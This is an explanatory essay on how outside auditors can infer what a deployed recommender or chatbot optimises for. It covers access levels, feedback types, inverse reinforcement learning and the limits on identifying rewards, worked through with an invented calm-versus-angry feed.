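# Inferring what a deployed learning system optimises for from outside: group-by-group evaluation and its limits when the system learns from its users

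## What an outside auditor can see

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes largely from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Social media feeds, advertising systems and chatbots are familiar examples. Engineers choose a general form of program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure adjusts them until the program scores well on some measure. Nobody writes the line of code that sends a particular post to a particular person, so even the people who built the system have to examine it to find out what it does.

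An audit is a planned examination of a system to test a stated claim about its behaviour or effects, for instance that a feed shows people more hostile posts than they want. Academics, journalists and other outsiders who carry out audits mostly have black-box access, meaning they can give a system inputs and observe its outputs but can't see its code, weights or training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) describes this as typical of third-party evaluations of AI models at the time. Audits of platforms are much the same. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites a review of 176 algorithm audits, of which only one, an audit of mobile news apps, inspected source code directly.

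### Policy and training signal

An auditor asking what a system optimises for has to distinguish the system's policy from its training signal. The policy is the rule, learned or written, that maps what the system observes to what it does. The training signal is the quantity, a reward or a loss, that training raises or lowers.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes choosing a policy from choosing a reward signal, using an imaginary video app that picks the next video from a user's record of watching and skipping. A programmer could write the policy by hand, such as showing recent videos on the topic the user most often watches to the end. Or the programmer could choose only the reward, total watch time, and let a learning algorithm develop the policy by trying out videos, measuring how long people stay and revising the rule accordingly.

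The training signal is no longer visible once training ends. The finished policy takes in a viewing history and outputs a video, and it need not track watch time to do so. The signal also doesn't determine the policy, because the same training procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, depending on the training data, the starting weights and other details. Cen and Alur (2024) discuss this problem, known as model multiplicity, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

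On a large platform, part of the objective may not come from training at all. X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts in two steps, which Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, set out from the code the company released in 2023. A trained model first predicts, for each post, the probability *p* that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system then adds these up into a score:

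S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Training makes the predictions more accurate, but the multipliers *w* are the company's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. In 2023 a reply had a multiplier of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a 1% chance of a reply added as much to a post's score as a 27% chance of a like. Someone who studied only how X trains its predictor would miss that judgement.

Engagement means measured user reactions, such as likes, replies, clicks and viewing time. Platforms use it because it is plentiful and they already record it, but it may not reflect what people want.

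### An invented feed

Consider a feed that carries only two kinds of post, calm and angry. Every user sees the same number of posts, and the training signal is clicks. Users fall into two groups:

| Of every 100 users | Click calm posts | Click angry posts | Rate calm posts | Rate angry posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 12% of the time | 10% of the time | 4 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |
| 2 | 12% of the time | 30% of the time | 4 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |

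The two users click angry posts far more than calm ones but, when asked, rate the angry posts just as low as everybody else does.

Suppose the system has enough data to predict each user's click rates correctly. To get the most clicks, it should show each user the kind of post they click more often. For the 98 that means calm posts (a 12% click rate against 10%), and for the 2 it means angry posts (30% against 12%). If each of the 100 users sees 100 posts, the feed serves 9,800 calm posts, which get 1,176 clicks, and 200 angry posts, which get 60. The total is 1,236 clicks on 10,000 posts, or 12.36%. Showing everyone calm posts would have given a click rate of 12%.

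Angry posts make up 2% of all posts shown, and showing them gains the system 36 clicks per 10,000 posts shown. The average rating hardly moves, from 4 to 3.96, but for the 2 users who see the angry posts it falls from 4 to 2. The system shows angry posts only because it can personalise the feed. If it had to show everyone the same kind of post, it would show calm ones, because angry posts would get a click rate of only 10.4%.

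Real feeds are messier, but the pattern is plausible. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led finding that X's algorithm treats outrage as interest.

### Outputs, logs, code, weights and training records

Writers on audits usually classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but "grey-box" has more than one meaning. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a limited view of a model's internals, such as the probabilities from which it samples its words. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), it means access to a deployed system's records and settings without the model's weights. It is therefore safer to specify what the auditor has access to.

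An auditor who has only the invented feed's outputs sees just what reaches the accounts they run or borrow. If they recruit ten users at random, there is an 82% chance that none belongs to the small group, in which case they will record only calm posts. More queries help, but companies may limit their number, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that such limits can keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor with only outputs also cannot study a filter on a model's inputs or outputs separately from the model itself. But the outputs do come from the system people really use, and for that reason Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit.

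A system's logs record which posts went to whom, what users typed, what the system answered and which outside tools it called. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm that deploys another company's AI assistant, which over several weeks begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare its logs, instructions and stored documents to look for tampering, but cannot inspect the model. The company that made the model can check whether corrupted training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator starts with little more than the harmful answers.

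An auditor with a full log of the invented feed could see at once that all the angry posts go to 2 users in 100, who click 30% of them, but not that the other 98 would click 10% of angry posts if shown them. The finished policy never shows those users any, and the log only records responses to posts that were shown.

Even a system's source code may not show an auditor what it optimises for. The best test so far is X's released code, which runs to roughly 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer started from the timeline that users see and traced each decision backwards until they had either explained it from the code or could go no further. In the version released in September 2025, they found 13 dead ends, where running code depends on a model, list or setting missing from the release. One is the model that scores posts. Another is the set of multipliers in the score. The code lists 30, all with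 a default value of zero, and X sets the real values elsewhere, so a reader can learn which reactions X predicts but not which ones it rewards.

Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to settings in leftover 2023 files that the 2025 product no longer uses. An auditor who did not check for this would have reported on code that X had abandoned. X has since disclosed more. It released a rewritten system in January 2026, which their audit does not cover, and Li and Gao report that in August it published ranking multipliers, in which the multiplier for a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5. Outsiders still cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

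Auditors who have the weights can run the policy on any input, as often as they like. They can also trace the model's internal activity and train it further to bring out dormant behaviour. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every part. An auditor with the weights of the invented feed could make up a history full of clicks on angry posts and run the policy on it, without needing to find the 2 users. But they would have to think of trying that history, and nothing in the weights is labelled "clicks".

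The direct evidence of the training signal is in the training records: the data, the objective, the settings and the results of internal tests. Casper and colleagues call access to these records "outside-the-box" access. Around 2017, according to Cen and Alur, one of the objectives behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. The company's data scientists later found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with the training records could have questioned the five-to-one ratio in 2017. It is less clear whether they could have predicted its effects, because the records cover how a company made a model, and finding out how it behaves requires testing it.

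### Why the same query cannot be replayed

A spam filter is a fixed classifier that takes in a message and returns a label. An auditor can write a thousand test messages, run them, change one word in each and run them again. As long as nobody has altered the filter, any difference in the labels comes from the changed word.

A personalised system does not allow this. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, model a platform as an unknown function of two inputs:

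A(S, H) → a probability for each item the platform could show next

Here S stands for the signals attached to an account, such as age, gender or location, and H for its history, meaning every item the platform has shown it and what the user did each time. Auditors can choose much of S when they open an account, but they have to build H one item at a time, and H depends partly on what the platform chose to show them earlier.

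The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of posts. Even in the invented feed, each step has four possible outcomes (calm or angry, clicked or not), so there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible histories after twenty posts. A real platform has millions of posts and a dozen ways to react, so no auditor will cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible histories.

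Refreshing the page does not repeat the query, because the account's history is now one step longer. The auditor never observes what the same account would have received at that moment if its stated age had been different or it had skipped one post last week. Morosini and colleagues note that auditors cannot query the algorithm again with altered inputs and must work from the histories that actually occurred. Auditors usually work around this by running many matched accounts, often sock puppets that imitate users, and comparing them as groups.

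Chatbots fall in between. If the conversation is the model's whole input, an auditor can send the same text again, though random sampling will vary the wording of the answer. A chatbot that stores memories of earlier conversations is closer to a feed. With either kind, the provider may have replaced the model without notice, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun name as a main obstacle to reproducing a black-box finding.

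### Three kinds of feedback

Quite different things can cause a system's answers to change after people use it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes documentation that developers keep updating. It distinguishes three kinds of feedback and explains them using a chatbot as an example.

In control feedback, what the system observes affects what it does next, but its policy stays the same. An ordinary thermostat turns on the furnace when the room cools, and that rule never changes. Similarly, if someone asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe and then mentions a nut allergy, the chatbot leaves almonds out of the next recipe because the allergy is now part of the conversation, without any change to its weights.

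In behaviour feedback, data from a system's use changes its policy. For example, users mark answers with a thumbs up or down, the developer trains the model further on those marks, and a month later someone who asks for a dinner recipe in the same words as an earlier user gets a different kind of answer. Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 with this kind of training in mind, and let users flag biased or inappropriate replies for use in later updates. A system is feedback-driven if its developers update its policy on data from its own use, whether continuously or in releases.

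Exogenous feedback occurs when the world around the system changes in response to it. If enough people get their recipes from chatbots, cookery sites may lose readers and close, or fill up with recipes that chatbots wrote. That would change both the questions people ask and the text available to train the next model. The developer's reward may not measure any of these changes. A system could in principle learn to anticipate them, but Gilbert and colleagues doubt that this is possible in practice, because the system would need very rich observations and a very long planning horizon.

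From outside, control and behaviour feedback can look identical. Suppose an auditor clicks an angry post and the feed then shows more angry posts. A fixed policy may be responding to the longer history, or the company may have retrained the policy. The auditor can repeat the same steps with a new account a month later. If the policy is fixed, the new account should get much the same treatment, apart from chance, but if the company has retrained it in the meantime, the treatment may differ. A different result would still not prove retraining, because the people who write the posts may have become angrier during that month, and an auditor can rarely distinguish the two explanations from outputs alone.

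## What behaviour reveals about an objective

### Four meanings of "optimises for"

Someone who says that a feed optimises for outrage may mean that its designers set out to spread outrage, that the company trained it on a quantity that rises with outrage, that it behaves as a system seeking outrage would behave, or that people see more outrage because of it. In the invented feed these come apart. Suppose its designers wanted a feed that people enjoy:

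| Meaning | In the invented feed | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's purpose | Posts that people enjoy | Internal documents, testimony from staff |
| Training signal | Clicks | Training records |
| Revealed objective | Clicks, or anything else that would lead to the same choices | The feed's choices for different users and situations |
| Effect in the world | 2 users in 100 see only angry posts, which they rate 2 out of 5 | A comparison with what those users would otherwise have seen |

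A revealed objective is one that would explain the system's observed behaviour if the system were pursuing it. Economists use the same idea when they infer a shopper's preferences from purchases. The definition leaves open whether anything inside the system corresponds to the objective.

Evidence about one of the four is weak evidence about the others. Designers often train on a stand-in for what they want. For example, the makers of one health-care algorithm wanted to find the sickest patients but trained it to predict medical costs. Facebook's extra weight on emoji reactions favoured low-quality news, but that doesn't show that anyone at the company wanted this result. An auditor also can't tell what the policy does just from knowing the training signal.

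To measure a system's effect, an outside auditor has to make a comparison, as researchers did between Twitter's ranked timeline and a chronological one. Inferring the system's revealed objective requires a theory of how objectives lead to behaviour.

### Whether a system would act differently

A system can reliably bring about an outcome without pursuing it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that is just the right size to block a pipe. The rock is very good at stopping the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is different, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Under the paper's test, a system pursues an outcome if a change in how its actions affect that outcome would lead it to act differently.

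Their main illustration is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, going right succeeds with probability 0.30, and a mouse that has had enough trials to notice the change will go left.

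The test can also distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. The mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese. But if the experimenter lets the mouse find cheese equally often wherever it stands, it stops responding to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

The same test works on the invented feed. Suppose the 98 users come to prefer angry posts, rating them 5 out of 5 and calm posts 1, but go on clicking exactly as before. A feed trained on clicks will keep showing them calm posts, however often the company retrains it. Suppose instead that the other 2 users start to click only 5% of angry posts. After retraining, the feed will switch them to calm posts. The feed changes when clicks change but not when ratings do, which is good evidence that its objective involves clicks.

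The words "after retraining" matter because a fixed policy may not adapt when the effects of its actions change. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an already installed thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, that thermostat has no goal. The thermostat together with its design process does pass the test, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater. Likewise, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of a reinforcement learning system as pursuing a goal but not, in general, the frozen policy it produces. An auditor who queries a fixed policy can therefore miss the adaptation that would reveal its objective. A feedback-driven system keeps training during use, so an auditor has a chance to observe that adaptation.

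Kenton and colleagues apply the test to the worry that recommender systems may push people towards extreme views because people with extreme views click more predictably. In earlier work, Tom Everitt, a co-author, and other colleagues had proposed a safeguard in which the company trains the recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fitted it to past click data, the data already reflect how people's opinions shifted in response to recommendations. If people had shifted differently, the predicted clicks would have been different, and so would the policy. By the test, such a recommender influences opinions in a goal-directed way, although the diagram of the safeguard shows no incentive to do so.

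The test is hard to use for auditing a platform because the proof that it finds the right goals assumes that the experimenter can alter every part of the environment separately and that the system always responds optimally. Outsiders cannot change how millions of people react to angry posts, but they can make their own accounts react differently, or wait for the environment to change and see how the system responds.

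### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour, reversing the usual problem of finding a policy that collects as much of a given reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem formally and gave three algorithms for it. They had in mind both machines that learn from human experts and scientists who want to know what a natural system is optimising. An auditor is in a similar position to those scientists.

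The method needs a description of the environment: the possible states, the possible actions, and for each action *a* a table Pₐ of the probabilities that it leads from one state to another. It also needs a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The observer then takes a candidate reward R, which gives a number to each state, and works out how much each state would be worth in the long run if the system kept to its policy. That value V is the state's own reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows:

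V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

P₁ is the table for the action that the policy picks, and I is the identity matrix. The last step is to check whether the system could do better by departing from its policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives Ng and Russell's condition: the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action *a* and in every state,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The action the system takes must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to. Every reward function R that satisfies this condition is a possible answer.

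Take one of the 2 users who see only angry posts in the invented feed. There are two states: the user has just clicked a post, with reward *c*, or has just ignored one, with reward *n*. An angry post leads to a click with probability 0.30 and a calm one with probability 0.12, whatever happened before. The condition then shrinks to

(0.30 − 0.12)(c − n) ≥ 0

So the auditor learns only that the reward for a click is at least as high as the reward for no click. The two rewards could be 1 and 0, 1,000 and 0, or 5 and 4.99. Both could even be 0, because an all-zero reward makes every policy equally good and so fits any behaviour.

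Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and suggested two rules for choosing among the rewards that fit. The first is to choose rewards under which the observed policy beats the next best action by the widest margin, within a limit on the size of rewards. The second is to favour rewards that are small, and zero in most states. Together, the rules form a problem that linear programming can solve quickly. When the observer has only samples of behaviour instead of the whole policy, the algorithm describes the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features. It finds weights under which the observed behaviour beats a set of rival policies, works out the best policy for those weights, adds it to the rivals and repeats.

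The answer these rules give comes partly from the rules themselves. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the margin rule on its own assigns 1 to a click and −1 to an ignored post, even though nothing in the feed's behaviour suggests that ignored posts are penalised.

### Rewards that no behaviour can separate

An objective is identifiable if no rival objective predicts the same available observations. Much of the ambiguity about rewards remains even with unlimited data. The simplest case is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. A feed that receives a reward of 2 per click makes the same best choices as one that receives 1. This ambiguity is harmless for most purposes because both feeds rank all outcomes in the same order.

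Potential shaping is less obvious. Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* as follows:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The change adds a bonus for arriving in a state and a penalty for leaving it. Along any path, the penalty one step later cancels each bonus, so only the starting state's −Φ remains. Since every policy starts from the same state, the change adds the same constant to each policy's total reward and does not alter their ranking.

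For example, let a user be either bored or interested, with Φ = 0 for bored, Φ = 10 for interested and γ = 0.9. The bonus is then 9 points when a bored user becomes interested, −1 for each step the user stays interested, and −10 when an interested user becomes bored. This bonus can't affect what the feed does. If a bored user becomes interested and then bored again, it adds 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If the user stays interested for ever, it adds 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9 − 9 = 0. Someone reading the list of bonuses might still think that the company had built the feed to win over bored users.

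The amount of further ambiguity depends on how consistently the system picks the best action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain possible when an observer has unlimited data of various kinds. If the system always takes the best action, the observer learns only which actions are best in each state. For example, a system that always shows the post most likely to be clicked gives the same feed to a user who clicks 30% of angry posts and 12% of calm ones as to a user who clicks 30% and 29%.

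Noisy behaviour reveals more about an objective than optimal behaviour does, because the frequencies of a system's choices can show how much better one option is than another. A Boltzmann-rational system picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how consistently it picks the better option. At β = 0 it picks at random, and at a very high β it nearly always picks the best. Between these extremes, it picks a slightly worse option more often than a much worse one. Knowing β removes the ambiguity from positive scaling, but not from potential shaping or from what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same.

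S′-redistribution can turn a reward for clicks into a reward for being ignored. Suppose the reward may depend on which post the feed showed as well as on what the user did. If a feed gets 1 point for each click, its expected reward from one of the 2 users is 0.30 for showing an angry post and 0.12 for a calm one. Suppose a second feed gets nothing for clicks, but gets 3/7 of a point whenever the user ignores an angry post and 3/22 of a point whenever the user ignores a calm one. Its expected reward is also 0.70 × 3/7 = 0.30 for an angry post and 0.88 × 3/22 = 0.12 for a calm one. The two feeds therefore behave identically, including how often they make mistakes.

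This ambiguity doesn't matter to anyone who only wants a policy that does well in the same environment, since either reward will do. Skalse and colleagues show that it matters when the environment changes. Suppose the 2 users start clicking only 5% of angry posts. For the feed with a reward for clicks, the expected reward from an angry post is now 0.05, so it switches to calm ones. For the feed with a reward for being ignored, it is 0.95 × 3/7, or about 0.41, so it goes on showing angry posts. They prove that wherever the new environment differs from the old, any prediction one likes follows from some reward that fits all the old behaviour. The result depends on letting the reward vary with what happens after the action, and this particular ambiguity disappears if it can't. Auditors usually want to know a system's objective in order to predict what it will do in new circumstances, so the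 ambiguity matters a great deal to them.

### The planner and the reward

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the system turns a reward into behaviour, whether by always taking the best action or by making mistakes of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They were writing about people, who have systematic biases, but the question also applies to a feed, because an outside auditor doesn't know how competent it is.

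Their argument begins by splitting behaviour into two parts. A person has a reward function R and a planner *p*, which stands for all their skill, ignorance and bias in pursuing it. Together these produce the policy π:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out both *p* and R.

Many pairs of planner and reward fit the same behaviour. Any reward fits an observed policy π if the planner ignores the reward and always follows π. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three absurd pairs that fit any behaviour. In the first, the planner follows π blindly and the reward is always zero. In the second, the planner greedily takes the action with the highest reward, which is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. In the third, the planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and doing what π does earns −1. Every pair also has a mirror image that produces the same behaviour, in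 which the rewards change sign and the planner is reversed, so that a planner that sought the highest reward now seeks the lowest, and vice versa.

We would usually rule out such oddities by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A very short extra program can compute the policy from any pair that fits it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few lines of code can also build each of the three absurd pairs from the policy, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit. A pair's mirror image differs from it by only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

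The last premise is that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to state how strong this bias is in every situation and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that with each other and sometimes with themselves. The policy contains none of this information. If the premise is right, favouring simpler pairs leads away from the reasonable one. Someone who then acts on the inferred reward can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

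Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last premise as a conjecture, and it is the easiest to attack. The reasonable pair is complex, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might well work through their actual wants and biases. One can also object that the same argument would apply to physics. The history of the universe can be split into absurd laws and starting conditions, such as a law that lists everything that happens, yet looking for simple laws has served physicists well. These objections are good ones against the three absurd pairs but much weaker against the mirror image, which is only a few symbols longer than the reasonable pair. A difference that small can depend on the choice of programming language.

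The argument applies to the invented feed, whose objective an auditor and the company could easily dispute. The auditor says the feed competently maximises clicks. The company says it optimises for satisfaction but mistakenly treats every click as a sign of approval. Because both descriptions predict the same posts for all 100 users, the feed's behaviour can't settle which is right, though the training records could.

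### More environments and explicit assumptions

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to watch the system in several environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity into two parts. The representational part, which they regard as superficial, covers rewards that differ only by scaling or an added constant. The experimental part covers rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one observed. An observer who can choose the environments can remove the experimental part. Their algorithm picks each new environment to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible, and the number of environments it needs grows only with log(d/ε), where *d* reflects the size of the problem and ε is the error allowed. In a simple maze, it did much better than methods that used a single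 environment.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a related result for systems whose behaviour includes a known kind of randomness. An observer who sees such a system pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can recover the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when two environments are not enough. If one potential function in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same false one, the false reward fits both sets of behaviour.

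An outsider can rarely move a platform into a new environment, but the environment may change by itself. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that one expert in a changing environment can provide the same information as several experts in different ones, if the expert adapts and the reward stays the same. Suppose an election makes the 98 users click 15% of angry posts instead of 10%, though they still rate those posts 2 out of 5. After retraining, a feed that maximises clicks will show all of them angry posts, while one that maximises ratings will keep showing them calm ones. Before the election, an auditor could have told the two feeds apart only by finding one of the other 2 users.

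Observing the system in more environments doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise. The company's feed that treats clicks as approval would also switch to angry posts during the election, and so would a feed whose objective was to minimise clicks but whose planner always chose the worst action for that objective. To narrow down the objective further, the observer has to assume something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they include a judgement about what counts as rational. They think that people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what someone else wants.

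An auditor has better grounds for such assumptions about a trained system than about a person. Training is designed to improve a policy's score on the training signal, so a widely used feed is unlikely to systematically do the opposite of what its makers trained it to do. Assuming competence is reasonable where the system has plenty of data, but less safe for a small group of users about whom it has learned little, because a bad recommendation for them may just be a mistake.

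Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any model of how a person's wants lead to actions will be somewhat wrong, since a complete one would settle many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Researchers have built in particular human traits, such as impatience and aversion to risk, or tried to learn the model from data. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, although the errors shrank as the model improved. They also cite work showing that a mistake about which options were available can be catastrophic.

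It is easy for an outside auditor to be wrong about which options a system had. Suppose a feed had run out of calm posts that one user hadn't already seen. An auditor who didn't know this would think the feed had chosen angry posts over calm ones, when it had only angry posts left to show. Mistakes about how far ahead a system plans are just as misleading. A feed might show a rarely clicked post because it brings users back the next day. An auditor who assumes that the feed plans only as far as the next click would have to conclude that it is optimising for something about the post itself.

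### Where the candidate objectives disagree

In practice an auditor seldom has to consider every conceivable reward. Usually there are a few serious candidates, and the job is to find situations in which they predict different behaviour. For the invented feed, the obvious candidates are clicks and ratings:

| Users | To maximise clicks, show | To maximise ratings, show |
|---|---|---|
| 98 of every 100 | Calm posts (12% against 10%) | Calm posts (4 against 2) |
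| 2 of every 100 | Angry posts (30% against 12%) | Calm posts (4 against 2) |

If every user sees 100 posts, the two feeds show the same kind of post 9,800 times out of 10,000. An auditor could watch the 98 users for years without getting any evidence for one objective over the other, but a single user from the small group would be enough to tell them apart. An auditor who recruits at random needs 149 users for a 95% chance of including at least one such user. Looking directly for people whose clicks and ratings disagree is more efficient, but it requires asking people what they think of the posts as well as recording what they click.

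Even then the auditor has only compared two candidates. Many companies combine several goals, so suppose that the feed scores each post by

click probability + λ × rating

where λ is the weight on ratings. The 98 get calm posts as long as 0.12 + 4λ is greater than 0.10 + 2λ, which means that λ is above −0.01. The 2 get angry posts as long as 0.30 + 2λ is greater than 0.12 + 4λ, which means that λ is below 0.09. Every value in between produces exactly the same feed. The company might ignore ratings altogether (λ = 0), or it might give them some weight (λ = 0.05) and truthfully say so. It might even count high ratings slightly against a post.

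The auditor can narrow the range by finding users whose clicks and ratings conflict less sharply. Suppose some users click 16% of angry posts and 12% of calm ones, and give the same ratings as everybody else. The system's choice for them switches at λ = 0.02. If it shows them angry posts, λ is below 0.02 and ratings hardly count. If it shows them calm posts, λ is between 0.02 and 0.09. A new kind of user narrows the range only if their feed would switch at a value of λ inside it.

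### A system that is still learning

All of this assumes the observed policy has stopped changing. A feed that is still learning also shows people posts that don't serve its objective, because it has to find out what they click. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a learner. The main example is a recommender system watching a person who is still discovering which films they like, but the mathematics also applies to an auditor watching a feed. The learner chooses actions and sees the rewards, while the observer sees only the actions and has to estimate the reward function, which doesn't change.

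They first consider a no-regret learner. Regret is the difference between the reward that the learner would have collected by taking the best action from the start and what it actually collected. After T steps, with R\* as the true reward, a\* as the best action and aₜ as the action taken at step *t*,

regret = T × R\*(a\*) − [R\*(a₁) + … + R\*(a_T)] ≤ f(T)

The learner is no-regret if the limit f(T) grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. If the click rates of 0.30 and 0.12 for one of the 2 users are the rewards, each calm post adds 0.18 to the feed's regret. If the feed shows 50 calm posts among the first 1,000 while learning what the user clicks, its regret is 9, or 0.009 per post. A limit of √T would allow a regret of about 32 after 1,000 posts and 1,000 after a million posts, or 0.001 per post by then.

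An observer can recover such a learner's best action simply by assuming that whatever the learner did last has a reward of 1 and everything else 0. An observer who acted on this guess would repeat the learner's actions, including its mistakes, one step late. The only extra loss comes from the first step, when there is nothing to copy, and it is at most 1 because rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the learner's own loss is at most f(T), the observer's total loss is therefore at most 1 + f(T). If the learner faces several states, the observer copies its last action in each state, and the limit becomes |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states.

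The term |S| makes the guarantee useless for a personalised feed if every history counts as a separate state. The invented feed has about 1.1 trillion possible states after twenty posts, so the guarantee would permit about a trillion mistakes. The auditor has to group similar histories, and the guarantee then holds only if the grouping preserves the differences that affect the feed's behaviour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the sizes of the rewards from a no-regret learner. For example, a learner with two actions might take the same one at every step. That choice is perfect if the action's reward is 1 and the other's is 0, but also if both rewards are ½. The learner behaves identically in both cases, so the observer's estimate must be wrong in at least one of them. The distance between the two reward functions is about 0.71, so in the worse case the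 error averages at least half of that, about 0.35, per step. The total is at least 350 after 1,000 steps, and more data cannot bring the average below 0.35.

A good learner's behaviour is ambiguous in the same way as optimal behaviour, because the learner soon stops taking inferior actions, and those actions are the only evidence of how inferior they are. An auditor who sees a feed settle on angry posts for a user learns that angry posts get more clicks from that user than calm ones, but not whether the click rates are 30% and 12% or 30% and 29%.

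Rewards are easier to infer from a Boltzmann learner, which keeps choosing with the noise described earlier while its estimates of the rewards approach the truth. The observer can count how often the learner takes each action and calculate the gaps between rewards from those frequencies. With β = 6 and rewards of 0.30 and 0.12, a feed that has finished learning shows angry posts about 75% of the time. An auditor who counts 75 angry posts in 100 gets a ratio of 3 to 1, and ln(3)/6 gives a gap of 0.183 between the rewards, close to the true 0.18. The method can't detect a constant added to every reward, so the observer has to fix the sum of the rewards in advance.

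For this method Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the total error. If the learner's own errors add up to no more than about √T, the observer's total error is of the order of

√(T log(|A|T/ε)) + √T

where |A| is the number of actions and ε the chance that the guarantee fails. The first term comes from estimating the learner's choices from a limited sample, and the second from the learner's own mistakes about the rewards. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average error falls towards zero. With several states, each term is also multiplied by |S|, and the guarantee gives less weight to states that the learner seldom visits. In both cases the exact limit also depends on the probability of the least likely action, and it becomes very loose when the learner hardly ever takes some action.

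The auditor also has to know β. If the true value is 6 and the auditor assumes 3, the estimated gap doubles to 0.37. The auditor could not detect this mistake from the counts, because doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged.

Between recovering the best action and recovering the sizes of the rewards there is a third aim, which is to predict how a noisy chooser with the same rewards would behave. The results so far are:

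| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible, with total loss at most 1 + f(T), or \|S\| + f(T) with several states | Open |
| Choice probabilities of a noisy chooser with the same rewards | Impossible in general | Open |
| Sizes of the rewards | Impossible in general | Possible up to a constant, if β is known |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer two conjectures about the open cases. They measure the error in the choice probabilities by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With a single state, they conjecture that some method keeps the total error to the order of β√(|A|T). With several states, they expect a bound of β√T times some polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. Proving either conjecture would also give a guarantee for the best action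 in that setting.

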